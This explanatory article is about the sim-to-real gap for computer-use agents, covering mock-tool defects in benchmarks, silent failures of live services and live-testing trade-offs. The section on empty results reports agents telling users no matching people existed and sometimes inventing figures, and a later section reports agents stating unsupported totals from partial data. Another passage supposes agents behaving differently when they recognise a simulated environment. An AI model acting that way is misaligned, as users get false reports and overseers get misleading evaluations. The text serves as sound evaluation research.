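# The sim-to-real gap for computer-use agents: how mock tools and simulated environments mislead tests and training

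## What is the sim-to-real gap for agents that use software?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in software over many steps. Some agents click and type on a screen. Others send tool calls, which are structured requests to a program that returns text or data. Developers mostly test and train both kinds in simulators. A simulator is any stand-in for the live service, such as a copied website, an imitation payment system, or a language model playing the customer. The sim-to-real gap is an agent's score in simulation minus its score in the real setting, on the same measure. A simulator that never times out may make an agent look better than it is, and one with clumsy controls may make it look worse.

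### What happens in an episode

An episode is one attempt at one task. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes one in which the agent must file an expense claim. The agent starts with a request in ordinary language and a desktop full of files and accounts. It follows a tutorial PDF, operates an old reimbursement portal, finds the correct amount among messy receipts, and traces the order through a mailbox and a bank site. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent has to ask about it before submitting the claim.

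At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot or a structured description of the screen, and replies with an action. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page lists the basic actions as click, type, scroll, drag and wait. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation. The loop is the same for an agent that works through tool calls, with text instead of pictures. When the agent stops or reaches its limit, a grader (a program, a person or another model) decides whether it succeeded. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the grader checks either the record of the episode or the final state of the machine. *OSWorld 2.0* grades the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task, so the agent can choose its own route. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average.

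### Why developers avoid live services

If the portal and the bank were real, every run would file a real claim. *ClawBench* (2026) does test agents on live production websites. For each task, human annotators identify the final web request that would have an irreversible effect, and the test software blocks it before it reaches the server. The benchmark has to leave out workflows that this method cannot control. Blocking the request also hides how the real server would have responded.

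Cost and access are also obstacles to using live services. *DynSTEER* (2026) ran its 509 tool-use scenarios on local code instead of live endpoints, citing downtime, changing data formats, network delays, uncontrolled cost, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a service will accept. These problems are worse in training, which uses far more episodes than testing.

Live services also change, so a score may be impossible to reproduce a few months later. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of live-web tasks expired within one year. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks on 108 live websites, warns that its absolute scores will drift. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot measures also interfere with automated tests. Removing these measures makes an experiment cleaner, but agents will still encounter them on the open web.

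### Kinds of simulator

Simulators vary in fidelity, meaning how closely their outputs and changes of state match those of the live service. Those with the highest fidelity run real software inside a virtual machine, a computer that another computer emulates. In *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, an agent uses the real LibreOffice and GIMP, with the same menus and bugs that users get. The environment around the software still tends to be too simple, because nobody else is using the machine and update prompts appear only if a developer adds them.

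A cloned site is a working copy of a website or web application. *OSWorld 2.0* has 31 self-hosted sites that stand in for services such as email, banking and team chat. The pages look familiar and save the agent's changes, but the people who made the copy wrote the logic behind them.

A mock tool has no screen. It is code that accepts the same requests as the real service and returns replies in the same format, without contacting the service. A mock payment tool, for example, might take an amount and return "paid" without involving a bank or checking for fraud.

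In a model-played tool, a language model replaces the tool's code. It reads the tool's description and the agent's request, then writes a plausible reply. Developers can produce thousands of tools this way at little cost, but because no program computes the answers, nothing guarantees that an account balance in one reply is consistent with the balance in the next.

Of the simulated parts, the user differs most from the real thing, because a person has no interface specification for a developer to copy. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the simulated user has a few facts about the task and answers the agent's questions using only those facts.

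The order is rough, since a careful mock of a simple service can be more faithful than a careless clone of a complicated one. Benchmarks also mix the kinds. For example, the expense claim combines real desktop programs, cloned sites and a simulated user in a single episode, and the final score doesn't show which of them helped or hindered the agent.

### The term's origin in robotics

The term "sim-to-real gap" comes from robotics. Training a physical robot by trial and error is slow and breaks things, so roboticists train a control program on a simulated robot and then move it to a real one. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering a nail. Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and by the company's account the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering is much harder to transfer because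 the hammer, unlike the floor, moves as the robot uses it, and a small error in the simulated friction can teach a grip that fails on a real handle. Roboticists responded with methods such as domain randomization, which varies friction, mass, textures and sensor noise during training so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training.

### The formula and its four channels

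Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose to carry this framework over to language-model agents. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task done in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The simulator is one such process and the real setting is another. The gap is then

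G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ is any measure of performance, such as the percentage of tasks completed, taken once in simulation (s) and once in reality (r). A positive G means that the simulator overstates the agent's ability.

Subtracting a real-world score from a simulator score measures the sim-to-real gap only if both scores use the same tasks and the same measure. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an older set of desktop tasks, and completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Both benchmarks are simulators, and the newer tasks take people about 48 times as long, so the difference is not a sim-to-real gap. Counting partial credit raises the same model's *OSWorld 2.0* score to 54.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on that benchmark, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes partial credit.

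The policy is the same in simulation and in the real environment, so a true difference in performance must come from a difference between the two processes. Liu, Chen and colleagues sort these differences into four channels.

**Observation** is what the agent perceives. Their main example is language. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) translated English questions from a standard test of tool calling into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the tools in English. A question about the weather in New York should produce a call to get_weather with the location "New York". When the question was in Chinese, models often chose the right tool but entered the city's name in Chinese. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Errors fell when the translators kept the key words of a Chinese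 question in English, which suggests that comprehension was not the main obstacle.

The figures assume that tools accept only English values. The grader required an exact match with the English value, so it would fail a Chinese city name that some real weather services accept. How much of the 15-point rise a GPT-5 user would notice therefore depends on the service. Language still affects newer models. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls in other languages than in matching English runs.

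**Action** covers what the agent can do and whether its commands take effect. Benchmarks usually offer tools with distinct names, but *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents a real case in which two servers registered tools under the same name and froze the software that connected them to the agent.

**Transition** is how the environment responds. A mock tool typically responds at once, while a live service may stall. Zhou and colleagues point to LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, which sets no time limit on requests by default, so a slow tool can leave an agent waiting forever.

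**Reward** is what counts as doing well. A test may count only correct answers, but whoever deploys the agent also pays for each call and waits for it to finish. Zhou and colleagues gave models pairs of similar tools in which one had "_Budget" or "_Fast" in its name but a higher cost in its description. The typical error was to trust the name, which a grader that ignored cost would miss.

Studies disagree about which channel matters most. Zhou and colleagues introduced 22 types of fault into 199 short tasks and tested 21 models. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points for observation faults, 10 to 20 for action faults, about 30 for transition faults and about 40 for reward faults. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, introduced similar faults for agents operating Android phones, and success dropped by 13 to 36 points across eight models. Changes to what the agent sees did the most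 consistent damage, and dropped or delayed taps did the least, because agents tapped again. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found the largest losses when they tampered with tool outputs and observations.

Much of the conflict comes from what each group counted under each channel. The observation faults in *AgentRobustBench* are typos and rewordings, which language models handle easily, whereas larger fonts or a rotated screen move the buttons. Zhou and colleagues classify a misleading tool name under reward, but the agent also reads it as text, so it could count as observation. The four channels are useful for listing causes but not for ranking them reliably.

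These experiments also don't measure G itself. Each compares a clean simulator with a deliberately disturbed one, so the "real" score is an estimate that depends on how often faults occur. When Zhou and colleagues tested transitions, they made the first tool call fail every time. If a live service failed on 2% of calls, a task with a single call would lose about 0.6 points on average instead of 30. But a workflow of 300 calls would have at least one failure more than 99% of the time, if failures are independent.

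### One hundred tasks, run twice

Even a perfectly measured gap leaves something out. Suppose that an agent attempts the same 100 tasks in a simulator and on the live service, with these results:

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Fails in simulation | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The agent scores 70 in simulation and 50 in reality, so the gap is 20 points. But its results differ on 30 tasks, of which it can do 25 only in simulation and 5 only in reality. The gap is smaller than 30 because it is the 25 tasks minus the 5.

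If the counts were 15 and 15 instead, with everything else unchanged, both scores would be 60 and the gap would be zero, but the results would still differ between the two settings on 30 tasks. A company that used the simulator to decide which jobs to give the agent would be wrong about 15 of the 60 it approved. Some disagreement is due to chance, since an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even when nothing has changed. Telling chance from a faulty simulator takes repeated runs, which are covered in "How can a simulator be checked against the real service?"

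The π in the formula means that each agent has its own gap. In *AndroidReality*, pop-ups and other interruptions lowered the score of one small model, GUI-Owl-1.5-2B, by almost 30 points and that of its sibling GUI-Owl-1.5-4B by just over 2, so no fixed correction would convert both sandbox scores into real ones. Such differences can reverse a ranking. If one agent scores 70 in a sandbox with a gap of 20, and another scores 65 with a gap of 5, the second is the better choice for real work, by 60 to 50. This limits a common defence of simulators, which *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes with some care, that comparing models fairly requires matched conditions and a sandbox supplies them. The comparison is fair inside the sandbox, but the ranking may not hold outside it.

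### Score, skill and conduct

The sim-to-real gap can refer to any of three problems. An agent's test score may be wrong, skills it learned in the simulator may not carry over to real software, or it may act differently in the simulator than in real use. A mock calendar that always confirms a booking at once can cause all three. An agent may pass a test on it but fail on a real calendar. An agent trained on it may never learn to check whether a booking went through. And an agent that recognises the calendar as fake may send strangers invitations that it wouldn't send in a real office.

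A simulator may accurately predict how agents score on real software and still be a poor place to train them, because training rewards an agent for exploiting any quirks the simulator has. Conversely, an agent may learn something useful in a crude simulator whose scores shouldn't be trusted.

Lee's essay is mainly about skill, the subject of "Does skill learned in simulated software carry over to real software?", and it applies the idea of a sim-to-real gap well beyond software testing. Lee argues that AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics because a training environment can reproduce those tasks almost exactly, whereas most office work involves other people and a wider world that developers can hardly simulate. This is plausible, but code and formal proofs are also unusually easy to grade automatically and reliably, which might explain much of the same progress. Lee also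 uses the term more loosely than the formula does, since a job with no simulator has no simulated score from which to subtract the real one.

Differences in conduct are harder to detect from a score, because an agent can complete the same task in both the simulated and real settings but take risks in only one. A grader that checks only the final state would give both runs full marks.

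## When do mock tools misreport what happened?

When an agent asks a mock calendar to cancel a meeting, the calendar should update its stored data and send the agent a message describing the change. A faulty mock tool may send the message without making the change. This is a silent failure, a call that a service reports as successful even though it ignored or misread the request. Live services have silent failures too (see "What do real services do that mock tools leave out?"), but a faulty mock tool can also mislead the grader, which may rely on the same message as the agent.

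Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, complain that developers typically reduce mock services to "endpoint-level stubs". An endpoint is an address that accepts requests, and a stub is code that returns a plausible reply without doing the work. A stub for a mail service might return "sent" without putting the message in the sent folder, so an agent that later looks for it there won't find it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly criticizes simulated tools with canned error messages and write operations that change nothing.

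Long and colleagues also describe a "mockability bias", where developers choose tasks that are easy to imitate and grade, which leaves out work that spans several services. In their benchmark, agents scored 11.6 points lower on multi-service tasks than on tasks with none of the complications they label, so leaving out multi-service tasks probably makes agents look better. Their remedy is 22 mock services with working web pages and databases, where the grader can check the final state.

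A database helps only if the tool writes the correct data to it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether tools in four published benchmarks work as described.

### Checking a tool against its description

The audit treats a tool's description as a contract and looks for calls that break it. One of the tools comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line and bills for it. The audit proceeds in five steps:

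1. **Write the clauses.** The tool's description includes the words "Line status must be Active". An auditor turns them into a condition that a program can check, and attaches the quotation as evidence. Other clauses cover what the call should change, what it should leave alone, and which inputs should make a difference.
2. **Choose test calls.** The software searches the benchmark's data for inputs that meet the condition and inputs that break it. Here it found a customer with a suspended line.
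3. **Snapshot, call, snapshot.** The software starts a fresh copy of the environment, saves the stored data, asks the tool to add 40 GB to the suspended line, and saves the data again.
4. **Compare.** The tool should have returned an error and changed nothing. Instead, the line gained 40 GB, a draft bill for $80 appeared, and the reply reported success. The code that should have refused the request was there, but a developer had disabled it.
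5. **Trace the grades.** The software reads the grader's code to find every task whose grade depends on data that the faulty tool can change.

Nothing counts as a finding until a person has confirmed it in the tool's source code. The first step also needs judgement, since a sentence can support more than one condition. When two sets of AI sessions wrote contracts for the same tools, their clauses gave the same result in 98 of 99 comparisons. This suggests good consistency, but both sets used the same family of models, so it doesn't show that two people would agree.

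### Six kinds of defect

Bellibatlu and colleagues define six classes of defect:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but makes none of the promised changes | A medical record system confirms an order and stores nothing |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts although a stated condition is false | A suspended phone line receives data |
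| Ignored argument | An input that should matter has no effect on the stored data | A car rental tool leaves the end time out of the booking |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the promised changes but not others | A calendar marks an event as cancelled but still lists it |
| Invariant break | A permitted series of calls produces a state that should be impossible | Two passengers hold the same seat |
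| Reset leak | Data from one episode survives into the next | An email from the last episode is already in the mailbox |

The last two examples are invented, because the audit found neither class in a published benchmark. The car rental and calendar tools come from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

One call can fall into two classes. In AgentDojo's banking tool, an agent can try to change a recurring payment to a one-time payment by setting "recurring" to false. The code treats false as a blank field, so the payment stays recurring, but the reply still reports an update. An agent that trusts the reply would give the user false information through no fault of its own. The car rental tool is even more misleading because its confirmation message includes the end time that the booking lacks. But no AgentDojo task uses that tool,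 so the defect can't affect any score.

### Does the phone-line defect change scores?

The defect changes a grade only if the agent tops up a line that isn't active, the grader depends on the affected data, and a correct tool would have led to a different result.

The first condition, that the grader reads data the faulty tool can change, holds in 1,135 of the 2,285 tasks in the full telecom file. The benchmark's own paper evaluates agents on a subset of about 114 tasks from that file.

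There is no evidence that the second condition holds in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the reference solutions, the action sequences that the benchmark supplies as correct. None of them tops up an inactive line or triggers the other tau2-bench defect, an airline tool that cancels a reservation without releasing the seats. But agents don't have to follow the reference solutions, and the researchers had no recordings of agents' attempts, so they couldn't measure how often agents trigger either defect.

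They tested the third condition by modifying the 1,120 reference solutions that include a top-up, suspending the line just before the top-up and reactivating it just after. The grader passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool but failed all of them with a repaired tool, which rejected the top-up so that the data never arrived. The grader therefore checks whether the data arrived, but not whether the line was active at the time.

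Repairing the tool wouldn't necessarily ruin agents' scores. The experiment replayed fixed scripts, whereas an agent would see the error message and could reactivate the line before trying again. The paper doesn't claim that the defect has distorted any published score.

### Medical orders that nobody stores

MedAgentBench has 300 physician-written tasks in which an agent works with the electronic records of about 100 patients. The agent can send a GET request to read from a record or a POST request to add something to it, such as an order for a blood test. The benchmark uses a real record server, but only GET requests reach it. When the agent sends a POST request, the test software checks that the text is valid JSON, a common data format, and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without adding anything to the record.

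The grader searches the transcript for requests that received that reply, then compares their contents with the expected order. Of the 300 tasks, 150 can involve an order. For 60 of these the grader uses only the transcript, and for the other 90 it also checks the patient's record, but never for the new order.

The developers chose this design deliberately and explained it in their paper. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, so resetting it after every write would be slow. Bellibatlu and colleagues object to the false confirmation, which the agent has no reason to doubt, rather than to the missing write. The original paper reports an "action success rate" for 12 models, ranging from 0% to 71.33%. This rate measures how often agents sent the right request, not whether a record changed.

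Sending the right request is still a useful skill to measure, and the grader measures it fairly well. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted single errors in correct runs. The grader caught every order for the wrong patient, every tenfold dosing error, and every run in which the agent reported an order it had never sent. An agent therefore can't pass just by claiming to have finished. But the grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check required before the order. Ghafouri treats the orders in MedAgentBench as proposals, which seems the right way to read the score.

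The benchmark can't reproduce the server's refusal of a bad request. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 50 of the tasks, for 1,000 runs in all. The agents sent 189 orders for services such as tests and referrals, and the server held none of them afterwards. The researchers then sent an order to the server themselves. The server created it when they used the address for service requests, but rejected the identical order with an error when they used the server's general address. Agents had used both addresses, sometimes switching between them in repeated runs of the same task, and had received the success message either way.

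The false message could raise or lower scores. It would raise them if the grader passed orders that the server would refuse, but none of the 251 passing runs had used a refused address. It could lower them because an agent that saw the real error might correct the address and try again. The effect may be largest for careful agents. An agent that reads the record back to check its order will find nothing, which contradicts the message it just received, and it might then send a duplicate or report a failure. Neither paper measures how often this happens, and results from the two small models are weak evidence of what stronger models would do.

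These results also bear on a general defence of mock tools in *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which presents a system that generates test environments automatically. The paper argues that mocks are good enough because they have the same interface as the real service, so an agent that sends a valid request to a mock Gmail has shown the same ability as one that sends it to the real Gmail. To test recovery from errors, the system makes 25% of calls fail with codes that mean "too many requests" or "server error".

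The argument is convincing for choosing a tool and filling in its inputs, as long as the mock rejects the same requests as the real service. It is weaker for error recovery, because an agent can often overcome an injected failure by waiting and repeating the same request. Repeating the misaddressed medical order would fail every time, so the agent has to work out what was wrong with it.

### How common are these defects?

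Bellibatlu and colleagues first audited 34 state-changing tools: 19 from tau2-bench, 7 from AgentDojo, 3 from MedAgentBench, and 5 from MM-ToolSandbox, which tests tool use with images as well as text. They confirmed seven tool defects and one grader problem, MedAgentBench's reliance on the success message. These counts don't give a defect rate, because the researchers included tau2-bench and MedAgentBench after already learning of defects there and chose many of the other tools by hand.

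AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which the researchers went on to audit every state-changing tool they could identify. Of these 25 tools, 17 passed, 5 did not behave as described, and 3 crashed the checking software. The researchers knew about four of the five mismatches before the software confirmed them. The fifth was in the calendar tool that keeps listing cancelled events, which was part of a batch of 12 tools they had committed in advance to auditing. It is the best evidence that the method can find unsuspected defects, but it is only one case.

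The true number may well be higher than five. The authors planted 51 defects in real tools to measure how much the checker misses, and it detected 11. In most of the misses, a clause covered the defect but none of the test calls exposed it. Some of the planted changes may have had no effect to detect, but a pass from this checker is still weak evidence that a tool works. The checker also flagged two of five harmless cases that the authors had built to look like defects. The authors confirmed each of the five AgentDojo defects in the source code, so "at least 5 of 25" is a sound minimum for anyone who accepts their reading of the descriptions.

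### Is a simplification harmless if the agent knows about it?

Every mock tool leaves something out, so an audit needs a way to distinguish defects from reasonable shortcuts. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the rule that "a simplification is benign exactly when it is advertised", meaning advertised to the agent. A note in a research paper or a comment in the code doesn't count, because the benchmark measures the agent's behaviour and an agent can respond only to what it can see. The rule also spares auditors from guessing what the developers intended.

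But a simplification that the agent knows about can still mislead people who read the score. Suppose MedAgentBench's developers added a line to the prompt explaining that the software checks orders but doesn't store them. Under the rule, the simplification would become harmless, but a reader could still take "action success rate" to mean that agents had changed patients' records.

Something like this has already happened. Stanford HAI's article *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) says the university's own benchmark tests how well agents "perform actual clinical tasks" such as ordering tests and prescribing medications. The article calls the record system virtual but leaves out the research paper's explanation that the system stores no orders. A line in the agent's prompt would be even easier to overlook than that explanation.

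Newer scores raise the same problem. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports MedAgentBench scores of 94.0% for its own medical model and 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and describes the benchmark as testing whether a model can "execute" record-keeping workflows. The team used its own test software with a running record server, so these scores may not depend on the false confirmation, but readers can't tell that from the percentages alone.

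Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude this problem, arguing that a metric's name has no fixed audience. That is reasonable for an audit of tools, but a benchmark's developers should state the simplification next to the score.

Another weakness of the rule is that it compares a tool with its description, not with the live service. Deleting the words "Line status must be Active" from the tool's description in tau2-bench could resolve the phone-line finding. The tool would then match its description, but if real phone companies refuse to top up suspended lines, it would be no more realistic than before. A tool with a vague description would pass easily because there is little for it to contradict. Disclosure can also change the test, since an agent that knows its orders aren't carried out also knows that it isn't in a real hospital (see "Do agents behave differently when they think the environment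 is simulated?").

On 12 September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent their findings and proposed repairs to the developers of MedAgentBench, tau2-bench and AgentDojo. Their paper records no reply from any of the teams. MM-ToolSandbox doesn't accept outside reports. A full repair looks practical, at least for medical records. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which shares two authors with MedAgentBench, gives each task its own record server in an isolated container. When an agent places an order, the server creates it and returns the new record. The developers can discard the container when the task ends.

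## What do real services do that mock tools leave out?

A mock tool can match its description exactly and still differ from the live service, because descriptions leave out much of what live services do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, looked for silent failures in commercial services that agents use as tools. Their opening example is a people-search service that filters by job level and company size. They sent it four requests:

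| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| vice_president | "51,200" | 0 |
| vp | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

Every reply had the status code 200 (success) and no error message. The service's term for a vice president is "vp", so "vice_president" matched nobody. An agent that receives this reply can't tell whether the database has no such people or the service didn't recognise the term.

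The third request had a hyphen where the service expects a comma, so the service ignored the size filter and returned vice presidents at companies of any size. This error is harder to catch than an empty result because 160,884 records look like a successful search.

### Comparing three calls

A single reply can't reveal a dropped filter, so Li and colleagues compare the replies to three calls. They call this a differential probe:

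1. **Base call.** Leave out the filter. Searching for "vp" alone returns 160,884 records. The researchers send this call twice to see how much the result varies by itself.
2. **Valid call.** Add the filter with a correct value. "51,200" returns 28,417 records, so the filter works.
3. **Altered call.** Change the value to something an agent might plausibly send, such as "51-200".

They then compare the number of records and the identities of the first five. If the altered call gives the same result as the base call, the service dropped the filter. If it gives the same result as the valid call, the service handled the variant correctly. If it returns no records when the valid call found some, the call failed silently, as with "vice_president". Any other result means the service treated the value as something else.

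The valid call matters because a working filter sometimes changes nothing, for instance if every record already meets the condition. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 inputs because the valid value had no visible effect. Some of these may be filters that the service always ignores, so the exclusions probably make silent failures look rarer than they are.

The probe also misses requests that are valid but wrong for the task. One car-sales service describes its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, agents chose "used" in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars.

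### Which mistakes produce an error?

A service's schema is the machine-readable description of its inputs. It can list the permitted values, which lets software check a request automatically, or leave them to a prose description written for people. Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors and set aside those that the services interpreted correctly. Of the rest, all 111 calls for which the schema contained the limit returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 for which only the prose contained it failed silently.

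The 111 honest errors are weak evidence of how the vendors behave. Every call went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through a single interface, and Monid's software rejected 110 of the 111 requests behind these errors before they reached a vendor. The software checks requests against the schema, so it can catch only mistakes that the schema rules out. The silent failures do reflect the vendors' behaviour, because those requests passed Monid's check.

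The authors work for Monid. They argue that the results make the vendors look bad rather than making Monid look good, but the study is also a good argument for the kind of checking Monid does. They published an identifier for every call so that others can look up the results.

The sample is also narrow, including only services available through Monid that read data without changing it, cost at most two cents per call, and accept a request the researchers could construct. The researchers altered the calls on purpose, so 44 of 61 isn't the rate at which agents encounter silent failures in ordinary use. In a separate audit of 2,501 public interface descriptions, 40.1% stated at least one limit only in prose. But the cause of the "vice_president" problem, a list of permitted values given only in prose, affected 0.3% of inputs in that audit, compared with 2.4% on Monid.

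### What agents told the user

Li and colleagues gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. One service's department filter accepts 18 known terms, but its description gives only one, "executive", as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service didn't accept. When the researchers put the accepted terms in the schema, failures fell to 0 of 89.

Of the full episodes, 94 ended with an empty result. Agents tried other values in 11 of these (12%), but none worked. One agent looking for information security staff tried "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". In 41% of the 94 episodes, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Only retries were counted as noticing the problem, but more agents may have suspected one, since most answers contained some hedge.

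Tests on two more vendors produced no empty results, partly because models can guess common codes such as "en" for English. The problem arises when the correct term is neither published nor easy to guess. Li and colleagues blame the interface, not the model. That conclusion fits their department filter but not every case. In *Semantic Network Management* (2026), a weaker model searched network records by identifiers that the records didn't contain. It got empty results and usually concluded that a fault affected no customers. On the larger set of records, it found the necessary evidence in 31% of tasks, while a stronger model found it in 99%. A better model can evidently avoid some of these failures when it can discover the right query.

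### Why a mock written from documentation misses this

The documentation for the people-search service doesn't explain what happens if the size range contains a hyphen. A developer who builds a mock from it will probably return an error or accept both formats, since ignoring the filter would look like a bug. An agent that sends "51-200" to the mock can then correct its mistake or get the right records. The live service would ignore the filter and return 160,884 records, and the agent might never notice, so the mock overstates how well the agent would do.

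Simulated environments can show silent failures, though Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that they can't show any. For example, a mock that looks for exact matches would return nothing for "vice_president", just as the real service does. But the developer can't learn from the documentation which terms fail or how, so the mock would match the real service only by luck. Probing the live service or studying recorded traffic would supply the missing information (see "How can a simulator be checked against the real service?").

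### Rate limits and timeouts

Many mocks have no rate limits, even though real services document theirs. In *AnyAct* (2026), a live web search tool failed on all 38 calls because of rate limiting.

A developer who adds a rate limit to a mock also has to write the error message, and the wording can change the score. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of offering tools to agents, and an MCP server is a program that offers them. Xu and Wu then made one call fail in simulated tasks and varied the message that five OpenAI models received:

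| Message after a rate limit | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause only | 5% |
| The cause, then GitHub's "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause, then an instruction to wait and repeat a named call | 88% |

A mock with the generic message would therefore give a recovery rate 53 points higher than one with GitHub's wording. Agents did just as badly when they knew only the cause, so GitHub's advice doesn't explain the low rate. They seem to have stopped because they learned that there was a limit. Stopping may be sensible, since the agents had no way to wait. The simulator let a repeated call succeed immediately, but a live service might not.

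When a call to a live payment service times out, meaning no reply arrives in time, the service may already have taken the money, in which case an agent that tries again pays twice. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which adds faults to existing benchmarks, prevents the call from running whenever it simulates a timeout. Trying again is therefore always safe, and an agent gets no credit for first checking whether the payment went through. A mock could reproduce the harder case by carrying out the action and withholding the reply.

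### Partial results and pagination

Live services often return long results one page at a time, and an agent has to request the rest. Agents can overlook even a documented limit. In WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, the search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions include this limit. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that when a model received five calendar events, it assumed there were no more. Among the scientific tools in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), most silent failures came from interfaces that exposed only part of the data, for example because of limits on filtering or pagination.

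Small test databases hide another source of missing data. The software that connects an agent to its tools often shortens long results before the model sees them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results from a deployed system. The software had cut 3,827 of them for exceeding a 6,000-character limit, breaking the structure of the data every time. One field in the shortened results reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls. A mock with a handful of records might never return a result long enough to be cut.

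Agents handle incomplete data much worse than denied access. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports on 2,100 runs, across four agents, in which the researchers planned a fault. When they set a tool to return partial data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one of these runs, the agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied access, 78.1% of runs ended with the agent admitting failure or giving no result.

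*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar contrast in six models, which treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. Asking two of the models to check each result made no clear difference. A mock whose only faults are error messages therefore tests failures that agents usually notice.

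### Changing schemas

An update to a live service can change what a request does without causing an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. A request to create a repository that specifies only a name makes a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. An agent tested on a mock of 1.4.0 could publish private code by sending the same request to a server still running 1.3.0.

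*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of change by modifying the tools of 123 real servers, guided by a study of how servers evolve. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored significantly lower after the changes. In one case, a revised description included an instruction to look up station codes before searching for train tickets. The agent then searched between only two stations instead of covering both cities, and its score fell from perfect to 5.

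### Testing on production servers

One remedy is to test agents on real services, as *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) does. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 production MCP servers with 220 tools, including those for GitHub, Slack and Google Maps, and almost every task needs at least two servers. Agents encounter real rate limits, page boundaries and version mismatches without a developer having to anticipate them. A model grades the agent's final answer against a list of facts, and the agent passes if the answer covers at least 75% of them, counting partial credit. Of the 20 models tested, Muse Spark scored highest, at 82.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 40.2%.

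These scores don't measure how much trouble the live services caused. Bandi and colleagues attribute 10.3% of failures to poor recovery from tool errors and 63.3% to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping early or combining evidence incorrectly. But if an agent mistook a partial result for a complete one, its failure could easily be counted in the larger group. The tasks also have no mock version, so the scores can't be used to calculate a sim-to-real gap.

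Live testing also tends to leave out the worst conditions. Bandi and colleagues required tasks to have stable answers. An expert also had to complete each task on the servers before it entered the benchmark, which would have excluded any task that an unreliable service made impossible. Some of the servers, such as the calculator, don't need an outside service.

As with other live benchmarks, the results are hard to repeat. Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each server program but can't control the services behind it, and they warn that some tasks may become impossible or trivial. Repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, suggest that this can happen quickly. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that 28 of its tasks, about a third, needed repair. Of those 28, 43% depended on outside packages, interfaces or web content that had changed.

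### Injecting faults into a simulator

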